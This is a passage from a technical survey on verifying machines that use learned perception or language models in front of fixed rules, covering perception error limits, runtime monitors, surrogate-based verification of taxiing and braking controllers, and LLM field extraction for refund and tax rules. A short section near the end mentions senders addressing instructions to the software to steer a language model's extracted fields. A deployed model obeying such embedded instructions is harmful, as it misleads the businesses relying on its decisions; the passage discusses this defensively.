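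In the 12 runs that still failed, the true state was outside the fitted set, according to the logs. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one steering controller, three with another and none with the third, although all three used the same perception networks and fitted set. The harm from exceeding the limit therefore also depends on the controller, and developers can test this by feeding each candidate controller estimates whose error exceeds the limit.

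The method also requires states that can be ranked by risk, so that an action that is safe in the riskiest state is safe in all the others. Braking meets this requirement, since braking for a car at 20 metres is also safe if the car is at 30. Collision avoidance often does not, because if the intruder may be slightly above or slightly below, a descent suits the first case and a climb the second, and neither state can be treated as the riskier one. Averaging the table's costs over a belief handles that situation better.

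### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

All these limits can fail in conditions that the data did not include, so designers add a *monitor*, a program that tries to detect such conditions while the machine is running. A monitor could use the network's own estimate of its uncertainty, but Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) warn in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* that a network can be confident and badly wrong on inputs unlike its training data.

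The researchers borrow a check from satellite navigation, where a receiver compares signals from more satellites than it needs to find any that are inconsistent with the rest. Their network marks the four corners of a runway in an image. The software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the marked corners, calculates where the corners should then appear, and compares the two sets. Four corners give eight numbers, and the aircraft's position and orientation take up six, which leaves two for detecting inconsistencies. In one case, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, and the check rejected the result because no aircraft position and orientation fit the marked corners. When the researchers introduced the same error into all their validation images, the check's results were clearly separate from the normal ones.

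The check fails when the errors are consistent with each other. If the network places all four corners a few pixels too far to the left, they still fit an aircraft pose almost perfectly, but one with the nose pointing slightly further to the right. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that detection is impossible when all corner errors are perfectly correlated. A camera mounted at a slightly wrong angle would cause errors of this kind, which the tests did not include.

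A slower kind of monitoring checks whether a whole environment still matches the one in which the developers measured the errors. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) first fit a range for each error probability in the original environment and calculate the chance of an accident over those ranges. They then collect runs in the new environment and calculate how likely its error probabilities are to lie within the same ranges. The result combines the two calculations, for example "with 90% confidence that the old ranges apply, the machine is safe in at least 95% of runs". If the new environment differs, the confidence drops, which shows the developers that the original guarantee no longer holds.

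This requires recorded runs with known true states, so it can be used to approve a new city before launch but not to react to a sudden shower. Astorga and colleagues' trees also need the true state when used as monitors, so they suggest using them at test sites with extra position sensors, where the trees can catch errors that have not yet caused harm. In one of their images, the network detected two lanes on a three-lane road, so the car was wrongly estimated to be in the left lane and did not steer back to the right. This was harmless at low speed, but the tree rejected the estimate because the same mistake would have been unsafe at a higher speed.

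Missed objects are the hardest case for any monitor that examines the network's output. A runway has known corners, so the monitor can detect that one is missing. If the detector never reports an aircraft, however, the monitor has no estimate to check. Only another source of information, such as a radar or a second camera with a different network, can reveal the miss.

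## Verifying camera, network and controller together

Developers cannot prove that a perception network satisfies its contract, but verification programs can prove weaker claims. They can show that the network's output stays the same under small changes to a given image, and that the whole machine is safe when an image-generating program replaces the camera.

### Small changes to one picture

A network is *locally robust* at a picture x₀ if it gives every nearby picture the same answer:

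$$\max_i |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) = N(x_0)$$

Here N(x) is the network's answer for picture x, and ε is the largest change allowed in any pixel. There are too many nearby pictures to test them all. If each of the 1,024 pixels in a 32 × 32 greyscale picture can go up one level, go down one level or stay the same, there are 3¹⁰²⁴ possible pictures, or about 10⁴⁸⁹.

Verification programs calculate bounds on a network's output. For example, a toy network takes two pixels, x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.2. One unit computes a = x₁ + x₂, another computes b = x₁, and the network reports an aircraft if a − b is above zero. Bounded separately, a lies between 0.5 and 0.8 and b between 0.4 and 0.6, so the calculated bounds on a − b are −0.1 and 0.4. The program therefore can't prove that the network always reports an aircraft, although a − b equals x₂ and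 never drops below 0.1. The proof fails because the separate bounds don't reflect that a and b rise together. If the program cuts the range of x₁ into four equal parts, the lower bound in each part is 0.05 and the proof succeeds.

Real programs combine such cuts with bounds that preserve some of the links between units. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 of them and still calls the verification of neural networks an open problem. The competition also needed a rule for rounding, because many of the programs calculate with exact numbers, while a computer runs the network with rounded ones. A picture very close to a decision boundary can therefore get different answers in the proof and in practice.

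Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, tested the local robustness of an Airbus prototype. Its network classifies a 32 × 32 greyscale picture as aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. They examined noise, which can change each pixel separately, as well as brightness and contrast, which change all pixels together. For brightness, they added one input to the network, so the verification program had to bound one unknown instead of 1,024.

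They also avoided about 60% of the runs, because a network that withstands a large change also withstands every smaller one. The network was much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. For 48 of 1,145 pictures, the calculation for noise and brightness did not finish within the limit of 80 hours per picture.

### Why a stable answer can be wrong

Those 1,145 pictures were the ones the network classified correctly. It got the other 197 test pictures wrong, and a robustness proof around one of them would show only that the wrong answer is stable. Robustness alone does not show that a network is accurate, since a network that answers "nothing" to every picture is perfectly robust.

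A person supplied the right answer for each picture, and the proof can extend it only to similar pictures, in which no pixel differs by more than a small amount ε. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a distant aircraft is 0.3 darker than the sky. When the aircraft moves by one pixel, the pixels along its edge change by 0.3, so ε must be at least 0.3 to cover the movement. But the permitted pictures then include one in which every pixel of the aircraft is 0.3 brighter, which is a picture of an empty sky. The network would have to give the same answer for both pictures, so it would be wrong about one of them. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, raise the same objection for small changes in camera angle.

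To prove that the network is right, engineers would need to define every picture that contains an aircraft. For the small networks that replaced the ACAS Xu tables, they can define "the intruder is close and straight ahead" as a range for each input and check every case. For pictures, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, by Cai, Fan and Bak, gives the example of a car five metres ahead, which can look so different from picture to picture that nobody can define it as a condition on pixels.

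*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes finding the right properties to prove as among the hardest and least discussed problems in the field. This difficulty also hinders regulatory approval. According to Christensen and colleagues, the European and US aviation regulators ask in their initial guidance for verification against a formal specification and for evidence of stable behaviour in all operating conditions, including rare ones.

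### Putting an image generator in the loop

*CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) proposed using a simulator to supply the missing definition. "Any picture with a pedestrian" becomes "any picture that the simulator can produce with a pedestrian in the scene". A proof covers all of these pictures, not just those generated for a test.

An *image surrogate* applies this idea to a trained network. It is a generative model that produces the images a camera could see in a given state, and it takes the camera's place during verification. If s is the state, z a few variables for appearance, g the surrogate and C the network and controller behind it, the action is

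$$u = C(g(s, z))$$

The picture is now an intermediate result, so the combined function takes only s and z as inputs. A program can bound its outputs as it would for any network with few inputs. *Generate and Verify* (2020) describes the guarantee as correctness "modulo the learned decoder", because it holds only for pictures that the generator can produce.

### The runway taxiing system

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso, Strong and Kochenderfer used a surrogate to verify a whole control loop. The simulated aircraft taxis down a runway at 5 m/s. Its state has two variables, the distance from the centreline and the heading error. A network estimates both from a wing camera's image, reduced to 8 × 16 grey pixels, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering angle.

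The surrogate is a *generative adversarial network* (GAN). During training, a generator produces pictures while a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves against the other. Here the generator takes the two state variables and two appearance variables. The appearance variables cover differences between pictures in the same state, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. The verification then goes through these steps:

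1. Cut the state space into 128 × 128 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree.
2. For each cell, bound the steering angles that could result from any state in the cell and any value of the appearance variables.
3. Calculate where the aircraft could be one time step later, and list every cell that this range touches.
4. Mark all cells more than 10 metres from the centreline, where the aircraft is off the runway.
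5. Mark every cell from which the aircraft could reach a marked cell, and repeat until nothing changes.

The unmarked cells are safe. A marked cell may be unsafe, or the bounds in steps 2 and 3 may be too wide, so a mark does not prove that a cell is unsafe. Proving that requires finding a run that starts in the cell and fails. Like the calculation in ACAS X, this one works backwards from failure, but it gives each cell a yes or no instead of a cost.

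The procedure would also work if a lookup table replaced the steering formula, because in step 2 a program can look up every action the table gives within the bounds on the estimate.

Katz, Corso and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position across its width, as long as the heading error is fairly small. The runway cells their proof does not cover are near the edges with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no room to turn. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

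All of this depends on how well the generator covers the real pictures. To measure that, the researchers calculated the distance from each training picture to the closest picture the generator could produce. The distances exposed a serious fault in one version, which produced only pictures taken between two dashes of the centreline. A proof with that generator would have covered a runway without dashes, and the list of safe cells would not have revealed the omission.

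### The emergency-braking benchmark

Cai and colleagues studied a harder problem, in which a car must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. The state consists of the distance to that vehicle, from 0 to 60 metres, and the car's speed, from 0 to 30 m/s, and they divided each into 100 ranges. One network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 greyscale picture. A second network uses this estimate and the car's true speed to choose the braking force 20 times a second.

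Analysing one time step at a time could not prove any cell safe, even for a car 60 metres away and barely moving, because the method rounds to whole cells. A car at 0.3 m/s actually stops within 3 centimetres. It moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one step, but if it starts at the edge of its cell, it crosses into the next one. The method then records only that the car is somewhere in that cell. The car could therefore be at the far edge, again travelling at 0.3 m/s, and cross into another cell one step later. After 100 steps, or five seconds, the calculation allows the car to have covered all 60 metres.

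Cai and colleagues reduced the problem by joining two or three control steps into one large network, so that rounding happened less often. With three steps, they proved 2,669 cells safe and found failures in another 3,463 by simulation. The remaining 3,868 cells, or 38.7% of the total, were undecided. Joining more steps made the network too large to analyse.

Making the controller decide less often also shrank the share of cells without a verdict, to 7.4% at 10 decisions a second and 3.5% at 5, because the car moves further in each step and the rounding matters less. But the car became slightly less safe, with up to 4.4% more failing cells. A designer who judges controllers by the share of cells with a verdict could therefore choose the worse one.

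### Resolving all 10,000 cells

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues decided every cell of this problem, using the same generator. Their program follows the range of states from each cell through the whole run without rounding it to the grid at every step. It applies cheap methods first and keeps the expensive ones for the cells that remain:

| Method | Cells decided |
|---|---|
| Simulate thousands of runs and look for a collision | 3,464 unsafe |
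| Bound all runs forwards from the cell | 2,208 safe |
| Tighten the bounds and split the cell into smaller parts | 551 safe |
| Analyse several steps as one network | 3 safe |
| Bound forwards to an intermediate step, then show backwards from the collision that no run can connect the two | 3,774 safe |

The whole calculation took 1,043 GPU-hours, about 1,030 of them on the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues had left open. All but one of those cells were safe. The earlier gap therefore came almost entirely from loose bounds, and an assessor should not read a large open area as evidence of danger. A cell labelled "unsafe" may also contain safe states, since one failing run is enough for the label.

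For the colour version of the problem, which has 3,072 numbers per picture, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with a smaller generator of their own. In 550 GPU-hours they proved 4,677 cells safe and 3,498 unsafe, together more than 80% of the total. Nearly all the remaining cells had not yet been analysed, and they estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

They had to simplify the perception network to get these results. The original network uses attention, a mechanism that lets every part of the picture influence every other part, and verification programs can compute only loose bounds on its output. With 10 GPU-hours for each network, they proved 120 cells safe with a simple convolutional network and 10 with a large attention network. But the attention network's average error in distance was 17 centimetres, compared with 38 for the convolutional one, so a designer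 may have to choose between an accurate estimator and one that is easy to verify.

### What the guarantee covers

Akinwande and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the surrogate system, and that no formal result connects the surrogate to the camera. How far the proofs apply to a real car therefore depends on the generator, and the generator used for the complete greyscale result is poor. It scored 0.45 against unseen simulator frames on a measure of structural similarity, where identical images score 1. It reproduces the average brightness of the scene but loses its structure. The newer colour generator scored 0.82.

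The proofs also cover a very narrow range of appearances. The greyscale generator has four appearance variables, which Cai and colleagues list as draws from a standard normal distribution, whose typical values lie between −1 and 1. In the proofs, each varies only between −0.01 and 0.01. A random draw has all four values in that range about four times in a billion, so the proofs cover little more than one picture for each distance.

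The colour generator's single appearance variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees, so engineers can state what the proof covers in terms of real conditions. The proof holds even if the sun jumps from the horizon to overhead between two frames, a stricter test than necessary. It does not cover rain, fog, a dirty lens or a different kind of vehicle ahead, and the pictures come from one town in a driving simulator, CARLA.

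An assessor who receives this kind of proof should ask for the range of every appearance variable, the generator's accuracy on real pictures outside its training data, and a list of conditions the generator cannot produce.

### Geometric cameras and deterministic world models

For some scenes, engineers can calculate the pictures instead of training a generator, as Santa Cruz and colleagues do for signs and runway markings.

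Estornell and colleagues extend the idea to scenes with several moving parts. One of their examples is a cart that balances a pole:

1. Separate the picture into the cart, the pole and the background.
2. Describe how each part shifts or rotates as the state changes.
3. For a range of states, calculate the lowest and highest value that each pixel of each part could take.
4. Layer the parts into bounds for the whole picture, then pass these through the controller and the equations of motion.

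The result holds for every picture that the geometry allows and does not depend on how well a network was trained to generate pictures. The method also handles larger pictures, up to 100 × 100 in colour, for which bounding the picture took between 4 and 26 seconds per time step. The bounds widen with every step and tended to be looser for larger pictures. The method also needs a scene that can be broken down into known parts in advance, such as a pole on a cart or a painted runway, but not a street where people in unknown clothes walk past parked cars.

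In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) keep the trained generator but remove its appearance variables, so their *deterministic world model* produces exactly one 96 × 96 pixel picture for each state. They argue that the appearance variables of a GAN have no physical meaning, so any range chosen for them produces pictures that the camera would never take. Without them, the bounds on how safely a run ends were between 1.9 and 69 times narrower.

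They also train the generator to be accurate where errors would change the controller's action. The training program hides one patch of a picture at a time, measures how much the action changes, and gives more weight to the patches that change it most. It also penalises any difference between the action on the real picture and the action on the generated one.

With one picture per state, the proof covers only a single set of lighting and weather conditions. The generator is also fitted to one controller, so after retraining the controller, engineers should at least check the generator again, and probably retrain it.

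### The cost of more variables and larger pictures

The taxiing and braking systems each have two state variables. The proof divides the state space into a grid, as a lookup table does, so the number of cells follows the same product formula. The braking proof took 1,043 GPU-hours for 10,000 cells, or about six minutes per cell. If the vehicle ahead can move, its speed becomes a third variable. With 100 values for that speed, the grid has a million cells, and at the same rate the proof would take about 12 years on one GPU. A fourth variable with 100 values would raise that to about 1,200 years.

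At the same rate, a grid the size of the ACAS Xu table, with 120 million states, would take about 1,400 years on one GPU or seven weeks on 10,000 of them. An aircraft maker could conceivably pay for that. But the estimate optimistically assumes that each cell takes no longer when the state has seven variables and that the pictures stay at 32 × 32 pixels. Cai and colleagues warn that the time could grow exponentially beyond two state variables.

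Appearance variables add to the computation less directly. The program can try to compute bounds that hold over a variable's whole range, and if that works, the variable adds little work. If the bounds are too wide, the program has to split the range into parts. Splitting the height of the sun, the wetness of the road and the density of fog into ten parts each would multiply the work by 1,000.

Larger pictures also need larger networks, and the pictures in these proofs are tiny. A full frame from a car's camera has about 2,000 times as many numbers as the colour pictures of Akinwande and colleagues. Shrinking the frame removes distant objects. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026), which verifies a network that recognises runways, reduces all pictures to 32 × 32 pixels to suit current verification programs. It counts a runway as visible only if the runway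 fills more than 25 of the 1,024 pixels, and it leaves out pictures with runways of 1 to 25 pixels, although a pilot would want to see the runway well before it gets larger than that.

Halving cells of the state space along one well-chosen variable at a time saves some of the work. Geng and colleagues tested this on the cart and pole, which has four state variables, so halving a cell along all of them produces 16 smaller cells. Their program instead picks the variable that most changes the controller's later actions. The cart's speed is a good choice even though no single picture shows it, because it determines where the cart will be in the next pictures. With the same 800 seconds of computing on an ordinary processor, choosing variables this way reduced the undecided share from 22% to 8%.

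On a braking problem with four variables, the same method left 56% undecided. That problem covers only two-second runs with starting distances between 6 and 8 metres. Two of its four variables describe the car's brakes and stay constant during each run, but each still adds a dimension to the grid.

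## Text as the input to a rule table

Some controllers have to act on written text, such as a passenger's refund request or a nurse's notes on a new patient. Each position in the text counts as a separate variable in the size formula, and it can hold any symbol from a fixed set of tens of thousands. Even a short message can therefore require a very large table, although it looks like a much smaller input than a camera frame.

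Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, cut text into *word pieces*, which are short words or parts of longer ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces, there are 2.5 billion sequences of two and about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five. A table with one byte for each sequence of five would fill 16 billion hard drives of 20 terabytes. There are about as many possible messages of 66 pieces, roughly 50 words, as there are greyscale pictures of 8 × 16 pixels.

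### Tables of word sequences

Engineers nevertheless built lookup tables for text and used them for decades in speech recognition and translation. An *n-gram* is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram table stores how often each sequence occurs in a large body of text. To estimate how likely the word w is after the words h, the software divides two counts:

$$P(w \mid h) = \frac{C(h,w)}{C(h)}$$

If "the flight was" occurs 1,000 times and "the flight was delayed" 150 times, the estimate for "delayed" is 15%.

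In 2006, Google counted the word sequences in about a trillion words of web pages. The resulting table kept only sequences that occurred at least 40 times, and took about 25 GB after compression. Google Research's *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* gives a vocabulary of 13.6 million words, and *Reranking Machine Translation Hypotheses with Structured and Web-based Language Models* (2021) gives the number of entries for each sequence length.

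| Words in the sequence | Possible sequences | Sequences in Google's table |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 0.31 billion |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 0.98 billion |
| 4 | 3.4 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 billion |
| 5 | 4.6 × 10³⁵ | 1.2 billion |

The last column stops growing at four words because few longer sequences recur 40 times. *Infini-gram* (2024) explains that without a cut-off, the tables grow almost exponentially with sequence length, so their builders usually stopped at five words and kept only frequent sequences.

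Most possible word sequences never occur because they are nonsense, but many sensible ones are also missing from even large collections of text. A trillion words contain at most a trillion different five-word sequences, about one in 300 billion of those possible even with a 50,000-word vocabulary. *Similarity-Based Approaches to Natural Language Processing* cites a test on Wall Street Journal text with a 20,000-word vocabulary. Only 58.6% of the three-word sequences in the test text had occurred in the 40 million words used to build the table.

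When a sequence is missing from the table, the software uses a shorter one, a method called *backoff*. A simple version in *The COUNT* (2026) drops the first word of the history and multiplies the resulting score by 0.4. This does little harm when the software is only guessing the next word, but it can reverse a decision. If a table of refund decisions has no entry for "did not board the flight", backoff eventually shortens it to "board the flight", which describes the opposite case.

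Neural networks replaced n-gram tables because networks can handle sequences that never occurred in their training text. A network turns each word piece into a list of numbers, and pieces that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. So "My plane never took off" and "they cancelled my flight" can produce nearly the same output. According to *HITgram* (2024), n-gram tables remain useful for small tasks that need speed and transparency. *The COUNT* uses them to help train language models.

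### A language model in front of the rules

To apply a fixed rule to a text, designers now use a language model to convert the text (the observation) into a few named *fields*, such as "hours of delay", which serve as the state. A rule table, decision tree or logic formula then turns the fields into a decision. The language model's role is much like that of the learned estimator in front of a collision avoidance table.

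A group mostly from Amazon Web Services (AWS), An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, use an airline's refund policy as a case study. A simplified version needs four fields and four tests:

1. Did the flight depart? If no, refund. If yes, go to test 2.
2. Did the passenger travel on it? If yes, no refund. If no, go to test 3.
3. Did the airline refuse to let the passenger board? If yes, refund. If no, go to test 4.
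4. Did the flight leave at least five hours late? If yes, refund. If no, no refund.

The four answers have 16 combinations, and a person can check them all in a few minutes. But a passenger might instead write, "We were due out at two. They kept saying one more hour. I went home at seven, and the plane left at ten past eight." The model might take the delay from "one more hour" instead of working it out from the times.

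| Field | Correct | With one misread field |
|---|---|---|
| Flight departed | Yes | Yes |
| Passenger travelled | No | No |
| Boarding refused | No | No |
| Hours of delay | 6 | 1 |
| **Decision** | **Refund** | **No refund** |

The rule is the same in both columns, so checking it again would not reveal the mistake. The list of fields does help, because a passenger who sees "hours of delay: 1" knows what to dispute.

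*Plant Memory* (2026) measured the effect of a similar mistake in software that diagnoses machine faults from maintenance records. The language model took the work type "preventive" literally and classified real wear failures as planned work. This removed 99 failure events from the data and cut the share of correct first diagnoses from 82.1% to 75.0%. The records were synthetic, so the rate in a real plant may differ.

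Translating the written policy into the rule can also introduce errors. The airline's policy first denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and lists exceptions such as refused boarding only later. The automatic translation turned both statements into unconditional rules that contradict each other. An and colleagues' software flagged the conflict when given a test question about refused boarding.

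It could not settle whether the policy's refund after a five-hour delay covers passengers who took the late flight. The tree above assumes it does not. People can settle such questions before the system goes into use because the policy needs translating only once, but every message needs a new translation, which usually nobody checks.

### Error rates in independent studies

Tax law is a good test because a wrong field usually changes the tax owed. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) used 100 invented cases from a dataset that also includes edited sections of US tax law, translated by hand into a logic program. The language model only had to translate the facts of each case. With GPT-5, the system calculated the right tax in 86 cases and a wrong one in 9, and gave no answer in 5. The logic program gets every case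 right if the facts are right, so the errors came from the translation.

The researchers then accepted an answer only if two separate translations led to it. Wrong answers dropped from 9 to 6, and unanswered cases rose from 5 to 10. Random misreadings would rarely produce the same wrong amount twice, so most of these errors were probably systematic, and running the same model again would not remove them.

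The stricter system also cost more by the researchers' estimate, $29.28 per case instead of $15.78. They assigned a cost of $270 to each unanswered case, the average American's cost of filing a tax return, and avoiding errors saved less than the unanswered cases added. In medicine, the stricter system could easily be the less expensive one.

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, compared this design with a language model that applies the law itself. They also changed the numbers in the law and in the cases, because they found signs that the models had seen the original cases in training. Averaged over their 12 models, the shares of correct answers were:

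| Task | Model decides | Model translates, logic program decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tax amount, original numbers | 58% | 83% |
| Tax amount, changed law and cases | 50% | 80% |
| Whether a rule applies, no arithmetic | 89% | 79% |

The logic program helped a lot with calculations, and its results dropped less when the numbers changed. For questions without arithmetic, translation errors outweighed the program's benefit. A designer with a simple yes-or-no rule should therefore test whether the fixed rule makes decisions more accurate. These models are about a year old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

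Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, tested how well a language model translates rules rather than cases. The model converted 714 sentences from requirements documents, such as those for a health-record system, into rules about who may do what. The researchers judged the results themselves, with help from a language model and without knowing which system had produced each one, and rated 95.7% faithful to the original sentence. Of the 31 errors, 18 recorded a permission or duty as a statement that one thing belongs to another, 7 gave a duty the wrong trigger and 4 dropped a condition.

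The researchers loaded the rules into the Policy Machine, a program from the US standards agency NIST that grants or refuses access requests. The program runs outside the language model, so no wording in a request can change its rules. It answered all 390 test requests as the rules implied, but it would apply a mistranslated rule in the same way. It could not check conditions such as "after registration closes", so a plain export made 98 of 715 permissions too broad. The researchers recommend leaving those permissions out of the export and having the application check them.

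To find mistranslations, the software turns each rule back into an English sentence, and a second call to a language model compares that sentence with the original. This check and a few simple tests sent 10.5% of the 714 sentences to a person and caught 26 of the 31 errors. About a third of the sentences sent for review were wrong, which seems reasonable given that only five errors remained.

### Commercial systems and their makers' figures

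AWS has sold a product called *Automated Reasoning checks* since August 2025. It does not make the decision itself but checks a chatbot's answer against a policy:

1. A language model converts the policy document into variables and logic rules, which people can edit.
2. Three language models separately translate the customer's question and the chatbot's answer into those variables.
3. A logic solver compares the three translations. By default, the product gives no verdict unless all three agree.
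4. The solver tests whether the answer follows from the rules.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". A buyer could take this to mean that the product recognises 99% of correct answers. An and colleagues report something quite different from 1,689 decisions on policies that nobody had reviewed by hand:

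| | One translation | Three translations that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 317 of 1,131 (28%) | 169 of 1,131 (15%) |
| Wrong answers approved | 27 | 10 |
| "Soundness" | 98.4% | 99.4% |

Soundness here is 100% minus the wrong approvals as a share of all decisions, including the many in which the product approved nothing, so a program that rejected every answer would score 100%. Of the 179 answers the product approved, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18. This is the figure that matters to a customer who has received an approved answer, and the developers publish it too. They defend the low approval rate by saying that a person can handle a rejected answer, while a wrong approval goes straight to the customer.

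Several hours of reviewing the airline policy's rules by hand raised the number of correct answers the product approved from 11 to 20 of 44, and cut the number of wrong answers it approved from 2 to 0. The test had only 62 questions, and the reviewers had used about two thirds of them in the review. A check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which is acceptable for customer service but too slow for a vehicle.

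Other companies publish error rates for filling in fields. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested 21 models for JigsawStack. The best overall, GPT-5.4, produced output in the required format 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of the values were exactly right, and only 46.9% of the responses were right in every field. The error rate in real decisions may be much lower, because the scoring was strict ("United States" counted as wrong if the reference answer was "American") and the models ran with little or no reasoning. Even so, a valid format doesn't show that the values are correct. Habib and colleagues found the same when they forced their model to follow a template, which made every output usable but hardly changed the accuracy.

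The number of fields to extract matters as much as the choice of model. If each field is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, all four fields of the refund rule are right in 92% of messages, but all fields of a 40-field form are right in 45%. In *ExtractBench* (Ferguson and Pennington, Contextual AI, 2026), no model produced even valid output for a financial form with 369 fields.

### Errors without an instrument to measure them

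Engineers can check a camera's distance estimate against a radar. They can check a field extracted from text this way only if another record contains the same information. The airline knows when the flight left, who was on board and probably whom the gate staff turned away, so its refund software can take all four fields from those records and use the message only to find the booking. Where no record exists, the customer can fill in a form with a box for each field, so no model has to interpret a sentence.

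Many other fields are judgements. Hospital triage nurses in the US commonly use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) describes the levels in one large dataset as nurses' first assessments, which are "quite prone to mistakes", while experts agreed on the levels in another dataset afterwards. A model that disagrees with a nurse's first assessment may therefore be right.

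Some reference answers are wrong. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, written for the company Cleanlab, Goh and Mueller (2026) report major errors in the reference answers of the popular extraction datasets they examined. Other reference answers are only one of several correct answers. The output of Habib and colleagues' rules exactly matched an annotator's version for 44.5% of sentences but was faithful to the text for 95.7%. The error rate is therefore about 4% if only unfaithful output counts as an error, and about 56% if any difference from the annotator's version does.

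*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) cites an audit of text-to-logic datasets in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading. "Every student read a book", for example, may or may not mean that they all read the same book. The paper's checker uses a hand-written English grammar to derive the possible readings, and a solver to test whether the model's formula matches any of them. Its verdicts were almost always right, but it gives none for sentences that the grammar cannot fully analyse.

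People do agree when the language is narrow enough. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), two experts judged 599 translations of technical specifications and initially disagreed on three. Clinicians also agree on triage well enough for their judgments to reveal a weak model. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), three clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.929 on 50 simulated conversations, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best language model scored 0.295, largely because the models relied on the patient's first complaint and made little use of later information.

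A designer can still set a limit on errors, but has to measure them against human readings. Two trained readers fill in the fields for the same few hundred messages, and their disagreements show which fields lack a clear correct value. For the refund rule, the limit can also ignore harmless errors, as a perception contract does. Reading a six-hour delay as eight hours doesn't change the decision, but reading a five-hour delay as four wrongly denies the passenger a refund. If a field remains unclear, the software can run the rule with each plausible value and ask a person only if the decisions differ.

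### Messages written to get a particular decision

People who write refund requests usually want the refund, whereas people in front of a camera rarely gain from a wrong estimate. Some senders will state false facts, which the model would pass on to the rule even if it translated the message perfectly. Others may word the message so that the model fills in the fields they want, for example by addressing instructions to the software. An error rate measured on ordinary messages does not cover these cases, because the sender can keep trying until one version works.

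The fixed rule limits the damage a message can do, because the model can only choose among the 16 combinations and the software can take the refund amount from the booking. A sender can still get the model to choose a combination that triggers a payment. The safest design therefore uses the airline's own records for any field that can trigger a payment, and has a person review large claims that rest only on the message.

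## Choosing between a table behind learned perception and a single network

Putting a learned network in front of a table gives up part of the table's appeal, because nobody can check the network on every input. It may then seem simpler to drop the table and train a *single network*, also called end-to-end, that maps observations directly to actions. Much of the public argument about this choice comes from self-driving companies, most of which sell one of the two designs.

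### What engineers gain by keeping the table

Engineers can test a table by feeding it states, without using pictures, and can correct it without retraining anything. After a change to the penalties, a program can compare the old and new tables entry by entry and list every state in which the action has changed. Retraining a single network to correct one mistake can change its action on any picture, and engineers cannot list all the pictures affected.

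A separate state estimate also helps investigators after an accident, because they can trace the fault to the perception network if the recorded estimate was wrong and to the table if it was right. The NTSB could reconstruct the 2018 Uber crash second by second because the car's software recorded how it classified the woman it hit and what path it predicted for her.

Mobileye, which supplies driver assistance systems to car makers, argues that perception and decision-making need different kinds of testing. Two people will agree on whether there is a car ahead, so developers can count perception errors in recorded drives, but they may disagree on whether to yield at a junction, which makes decision errors harder to define. The safest decision is also not always the best one. On a street lined with parked cars, a car could avoid every child who runs out by crawling along, but it would block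 traffic. Mobileye wants regulators to set the balance between safety and speed.

Recorded drives also cannot show how other drivers would have reacted to a different decision. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) calculate how much road testing it would take to validate a self-driving car instead. Human driving in the US leads to about one fatal accident per million hours, and they propose a target of one per billion hours for machines. At 30 mph, a billion hours is 30 billion miles of test driving, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. A car that averages exactly one fatal accident per billion hours would still have a 37% chance of completing that distance without one, so testers would need about three times as many fatality-free miles to be 95% sure that the car meets the target.

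For perception, they estimate that around 100,000 hours of recorded driving is enough, provided that two independent subsystems can each detect every object. Suppose the cameras miss a dangerous object once in 32,000 hours, and so do the radar and lidar together. If the misses are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if 1% of the cameras' misses have a cause that also makes the radar and lidar miss the object, both fail about once in 3.2 million hours, about 300 times as often as the target allows.

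### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

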